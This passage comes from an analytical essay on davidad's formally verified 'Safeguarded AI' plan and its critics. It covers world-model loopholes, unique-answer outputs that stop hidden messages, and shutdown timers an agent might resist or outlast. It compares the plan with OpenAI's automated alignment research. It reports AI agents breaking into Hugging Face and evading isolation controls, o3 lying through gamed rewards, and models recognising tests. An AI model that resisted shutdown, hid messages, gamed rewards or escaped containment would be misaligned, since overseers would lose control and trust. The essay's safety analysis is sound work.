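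The weakness can also be in the world model. In 2024 a reader who hoped to work on the plan suggested that the AI might find bugs in the model and exploit them. A valid proof would not reveal such an exploit. Davidad had already accepted that people would need to patch some holes where an AI could work out that reality must differ from the written theory, but he suspected there were not many.

The plan's main defence against loopholes in the rules is human review, with AI helping to find them. Davidad thought people could check the rules, like the scientific assumptions, even when they can't follow the AI's strategy. He granted that people are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines, but pointed to Google, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. However, Google's engineers can fix bugs that reviewers miss, whereas a missed loophole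 in these rules could be catastrophic the first time an AI uses it. Automated red-teaming helps, but a more capable AI may find loopholes that the searching model missed. Ammann wants better tools for showing auditors the edge cases and hidden assumptions in specifications.

### Problems with only one answer

In his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad proposed giving a confined superintelligence only problems that provably have a unique answer. To have it design a mask, for example, people would specify the cost, weight and efficiency, then add a ranked list of about fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature. Most of the tiebreakers don't matter to anyone, but with enough of them the AI can prove that a single design is best.

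The purpose is to prevent hidden messages. If 1,000 designs were equally acceptable, the AI could convey about ten bits through its choice among them, since log₂ 1,000 is roughly 10. If only one design is acceptable, the AI can only give that design or withhold it.

A unique answer can still be bad. If the specification for the mask left out how much air it must let through, the best design might suffocate the wearer, and the proof that it was the best would still be correct. Davidad limits the method to uses where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard, and he acknowledges that requiring unique answers is quite restrictive.

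### A timer instead of a shutdown button

If the rules turn out to be wrong, people need the AI to stop, but a shutdown button is hard to design. An AI has a reason to keep people from pressing the button if it gets more reward by continuing, and to make them press it if it gets more reward by being off. Kolly and Segerie quote davidad's alternative, a shutdown timer, which gives each agent a penalty if it is still running after its deadline.

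Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and can earn up to one point a minute. Its designers set the penalty for missing the deadline at 100 times the maximum reward, or 1,000 points. If p is the probability that the robot fails to shut down, its expected score is at most:

10 − 1,000p

A robot that does nothing and shuts down on time scores zero. Any plan with more than a 1% chance of missing the deadline scores lower, so the best plan has at least a 99% chance of shutting down on time, assuming the robot can shut down reliably.

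The deadline comes whatever the robot does, so the robot has no button to protect or press. It also gains nothing from a plan to take over the world if the plan needs a day to work. But the timer doesn't let people correct the robot before the ten minutes are up, and the robot may resist them if they try. If it could protect itself from interruption in two minutes, doing so would use up a fifth of its time and might be worthwhile once the risk of early shutdown exceeded 20%. Someone with longer-term aims could also help it with the laundry in exchange for a favour whose effects outlast the deadline.

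Davidad acknowledged these problems and conceded that any AI with enough time and power to save the world would also have enough to take control of it. The timer is therefore much more convincing for the narrow agents, which might run for a minute, than for the high-level policy that carries out the pivotal process. The calculation applies only to the best policy under the reward, so the plan still depends on formal verification to show that the trained network also shuts down.

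Other researchers are still trying to make a shutdown button work. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) recommend training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent would not prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, so it should have no reason to resist being shut down.

### Who gets to write the rules

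Kolly and Segerie object that the plan replaces outer alignment with a political bargain. The AI would pursue whatever the stakeholders negotiated. They ask who the stakeholders would be (candidates include countries, religions, companies, generations and people from the future), who would represent each one, how much weight each would get, and how anyone would measure what each stands to gain or lose in every scenario.

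The answers can change which policy is chosen. Davidad's draft requires a compromise that cannot be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off, and many policies may fit that description. Nash bargaining, a standard way to choose among them, picks the policy with the highest product of the stakeholders' gains over the status quo. The result depends on how the stakeholders are weighted. In a hypothetical case with two equally weighted stakeholders, A and B, doubling A's weight means squaring A's gain before multiplying it by B's.

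| Policy | Gain to A | Gain to B | Product with equal weights | Product with double weight for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

With equal weights, the solver picks policy 2. If A gets double weight, perhaps because it represents more people, policy 1 wins and B gains almost nothing. The calculation leaves out losses to anyone who isn't represented, such as people not yet born, unless a stakeholder cares about them.

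Kolly and Segerie mention the hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that red-teaming would help remove harmful desiderata. Davidad accepted in the annex that somebody must say something substantive about who gets a lot of bargaining power, and suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives.

An earlier proposal by davidad, which *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes, would protect individuals more directly. The AI's score would be that of the worst-off citizen, counting both violations of that citizen's boundaries and any shortfall in basic resources. The AI could not make up for harming one person by benefiting others. But somebody would still have to decide who counts as a citizen, and he thought some AIs might qualify.

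Ammann still lists gathering and combining people's preferences among the programme's open challenges. She is looking for ways to let diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods that work when the groups' preferences are only partly known. The problem is more manageable for a power grid, because regulators can identify most of the people affected and measure their losses in hours without electricity. A pivotal process would affect everyone, in ways that are much harder to compare.

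## Cost, timing and coordination, and the comparison with OpenAI's plan

Modelling the world, agreeing on the rules and proving that an AI follows them would take time that a less careful developer would not spend. Safety researchers call this the *alignment tax*, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an AI more safely. The first general criticism Kolly and Segerie list is that this tax is high. They thought the major labs would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power.

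The plan also needs help from AI systems very close to AGI, so the main work can't start until the labs have nearly built AGI. If AGI came sooner than expected, or some major labs refused to stop, the plan could fail rapidly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world model and the proofs take 24 months once capable AI helpers exist, while a lab that didn't stop would reach AGI in 9. The labs would then have to wait 15 months. If better AI doubled the speed of work on both the plan and AGI, the wait would fall to 7.5 months. It would disappear only if AI sped up work on the plan far more than work at the labs.

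People disagree about how capable the helpers must be. The reviewer who doubted the robot factory thought davidad was much more optimistic than they were about getting useful work out of existing models. As the reviewer remembered it, the two disagreed about whether AI systems made before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without people for a year at more than a tenth of normal productivity. If davidad was right about what such systems can do, the modelling could start earlier and the pause could be shorter.

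Kolly and Segerie also objected that the plan has many parts that must all work. Davidad gives it a 30% chance of success. If his four assumptions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 74%, since 0.74⁴ is roughly 0.3. They are not really independent, because better AI would help with several of them at once. But the plan also requires the labs to agree, and better AI does not obviously make that easier.

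OpenAI has since tried a much smaller pause. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59% the following week, but increased training of other models offset about 85% of the fall. A year-long halt that covered only larger models would similarly leave the labs free to use their chips to improve smaller ones.

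### What the safer AI could not do

The tax includes any useful work that the safer AI has to turn down. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad guessed that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough to have a unique solution, as his 2026 version of the plan requires. He called this a lot, but far less than AI could do without the restriction. He did not explain how he arrived at the figures. He expects the labs to bear one part of the cost anyway, because fear of espionage will push them to build secure containers for their models.

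A rough calculation shows when the restriction would be worth accepting. Let the benefit of unrestricted AI be 1, and let v be the share of it that verified AI would provide. Let p be the probability that unrestricted AI causes a catastrophe, and L the loss from that catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit. If verified AI is completely safe, it is the better choice when:

p > (1 − v) / (1 + L)

If we treat davidad's share of GDP as a share of AI's benefits, v is 12%. The tax is then worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 8%, assuming a catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as AI would do good, or about 0.9% if it would do a hundred times as much. Human extinction is surely closer to the second case, so humanity as a whole should accept the tax even at the 5–8% risk that davidad estimated in January 2026. A single company, however, would give up 88% of the benefit while its competitors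 kept most of the risk in place. The sceptical reviewer doubted that the tax was politically feasible even if every technical part of the plan worked.

Kolly saw secrecy as another obstacle to cooperation. Commenting as Gabin, he wrote that the formal models don't need to be public and probably shouldn't be. He recognised that protecting a model from theft or leaks makes it harder to coordinate internationally and to invite many researchers. This problem has grown now that davidad expects many thousands of scientists to audit the world model. A country outside the project would also have to take it on trust that the rules protect its people. Kolly thought openness might be acceptable if training in the simulation cost so much that no other group could afford it. That protection might end once computing became cheaper.

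### Delegating the problem or specifying a solution

In 2023 OpenAI planned to have future AI systems do alignment research. Kolly and Segerie called this a meta-level plan because it left smarter language models to come up with the solution, and called davidad's an object-level plan because it specified one. They did not think davidad's plan could start any earlier, because formalising the world would require very powerful language models, which they took to mean AGI. They added that criticisms already made of OpenAI's plan could also apply to davidad's, and that OpenAI's automated researchers might propose something like davidad's plan.

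The authors' main technical crux was how capable an AI each plan needs. They thought that an AI able to publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would be able to improve itself recursively, with each improvement helping it find the next, and that building the world model would take an even more capable AI. The labs would therefore reach runaway self-improvement before they could carry out davidad's plan, unless robust global coordination prevented it. An AI that helps with alignment research seemed much more attainable to them, so they concluded that OpenAI's plan "may still be more realistic".

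This argument weakens their hope that AI systems not yet too dangerous would build most of the world model. If those systems are already past the threshold for self-improvement, any lab that has them could start the process the authors feared.

The authors were right about which kind of AI would arrive first. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could also work on alignment. ARIA was then still working on the theory of its modelling language.

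OpenAI's November figures show that these abilities are uneven. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents still failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

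AI also seems to be speeding up its own development without a sudden takeoff. The Rundown AI cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. If self-improvement is this gradual, the labs can't rely on a single event, such as a conference paper, to know when to stop.

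OpenAI's plan was easier to start, but this doesn't make it more likely to succeed. The company writes that it does not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full recursive self-improvement. Over six months, its researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and some complained about the agents' research judgment.

People also have to check what the agents produce. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields to check, yet in October OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument. It revised fourteen others the same day. An error in an argument that a new model is safe would probably be harder to find, and a deceptive AI might put one there on purpose. Davidad's plan has the advantage that a proof checker rejects invalid proofs whatever the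 motives of the AI that wrote them. OpenAI's plan depends much more on whether training can make the automated researchers trustworthy.

OpenAI has moved some way towards davidad's standard of evidence. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration. This would be an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, the industries Kolly and Segerie cited as precedents.

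### Whether the plan fails harmlessly

Kolly and Segerie credited davidad's plan with one clear advantage, which is that if it fails, it at least "does not destroy the world with an AI race". This is fair for the research phase, since ARIA has already dropped parts of the programme without endangering anyone.

It is much less convincing for the full plan. By the authors' own account, the work happens when several labs are close to AGI and past the threshold for self-improvement. If the agreement to pause collapsed at that point, the race would resume with very capable systems and little time to prepare anything else. People who had relied on the plan would be badly placed to survive the race, even though the plan would not have caused it.

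The research is also partly connected to the race. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says the companies are eager for new, challenging tasks to train their next models on. ARIA will release its toolkit as open source so that the companies can use it to improve formal reasoning. He calls this a win-win, because better provers will make the toolkit more valuable. ARIA's contribution to the companies' progress is probably small, but it could make their models more capable even if nobody builds the world model.

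### The roadmap and the programme

The explainer's annex contains davidad's roadmap for a scenario where everything goes as fast as possible. He called the third stage, the labs' commitment, "the critical thing".

| Stage | Planned date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic experiments | Third quarter of 2023 | Theory advanced, but the promised toy game had not appeared by early 2025 |
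| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Davidad pursued the work through ARIA instead |
| Labs jointly agree to invest more in the plan | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Government money and a manifesto, but no such agreement |
| International consortium | 2029 | ARIA considers timely consensus less likely than it did |

Segerie checked the first three stages in a later review, which is evidently his because Kolly's profile lists only one earlier comment. He found the plan on track politically but not technically. He thought davidad had jumped straight to the third stage by winning about $74 million over four years from ARIA and publishing a manifesto with famous co-authors. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, had also joined as scientific director. Segerie's reading was generous, because the third stage required a formal arrangement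 among the labs, and neither public funding nor a manifesto commits a lab to anything.

Segerie still considered it the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, and thought it could do so somewhat democratically. But he thought it would probably not happen in time, and found international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than he had expected. He suggested that the plan might "decay gracefully" into building AI with ordinary software engineering and no formal verification.

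The £59 million programme began in mid-2024. Ammann writes that it originally aimed to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

By November 2025, progress at the labs had overtaken part of this design, and ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI. Davidad thought he would probably have rejected every applicant anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into its modelling and proof tools.

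ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to Ammann's programme page, it did so because AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can do little about a dangerous model that anyone can use without going through the gatekeeper. The May 2026 thesis therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI rather than to control how all powerful AI reaches the world. Davidad is now the programme's technical advisor. The programme ends in late 2027, two years before the roadmap's date for the consortium.

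### Technically possible, politically out of reach

When davidad published his plan in 2022, he expected the work to take five to ten years. Connor Leahy, another AI safety advocate, thought it would take thirty to sixty. Davidad later told The Cognitive Revolution that his range, 2027 to 2032, now looked too late, and that the method would need to be ready already. He still considers the method technically feasible, but he no longer thinks it feasible that every group with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt it or an equivalent, as the plan assumed.

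His main reason is China's effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argues that, whether or not the effort succeeds, Chinese leaders have enough reason to believe in it that an agreement to slow down is no longer in their interest. He thinks coordination would be very easy if everybody believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that perceived risk has fallen since about 2024. A big warning shot, "something genuinely different from misuse", could still change this, in his view. He also thinks a narrower agreement is possible, in which the United States and China would both restrict access to their most capable models to vetted organisations.

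The July break-in resembles the kind of warning he described, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The company also wants labs and governments to pace development together. These statements count somewhat against davidad's pessimism, but they are not binding, and the company hasn't dropped its 2028 goal. They also do not address his argument about China.

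### Whether ordinary training is enough

Davidad can give up on coordination without despairing because he no longer believes that ordinary training will fail to align language models. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he put the risk of human extinction at 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, down from 40–50%. In the later interview, he put the probability of doom below 5%.

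He explained the change in his conversation with Vals. DeepMind's Go-playing systems had convinced him that an AI could become a dangerous strategist without acquiring any wisdom. But language models absorb human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals, and he thinks this starting point is good enough that further development will make them better. He does not claim that the models of 2026 could flawlessly oversee a pivotal process.

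His optimism depends on how models are trained. In the interview he blames the lying of OpenAI's o3 model on rewards from automatic verifiers that the model had learned to game, and he urges labs to stop using such rewards. That advice is in some tension with ARIA's offer of a toolkit that would supply them. But a proof checker is much harder to game than software tests, so the toolkit might avoid the problem.

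Gabriel Alfour, who had told davidad that the models regularly lie to him, can cite the break-in at Hugging Face. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident shows that training had not taught the models to stay within the limits of a test when safeguards were weak. Because they were running with reduced safeguards, it does not show how the released products behave.

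Good behaviour is also hard to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, each of which can miss things. A model may recognise the tests, for example. None of these methods fully reverse-engineers a model, so they give no reason to abandon the authors' other premise, that nobody will be able to do this for an arbitrary model.

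Some researchers are cautious about extrapolating from today's systems. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work in 2023 and now leads a team at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that alignment is still "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but he thinks much will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.
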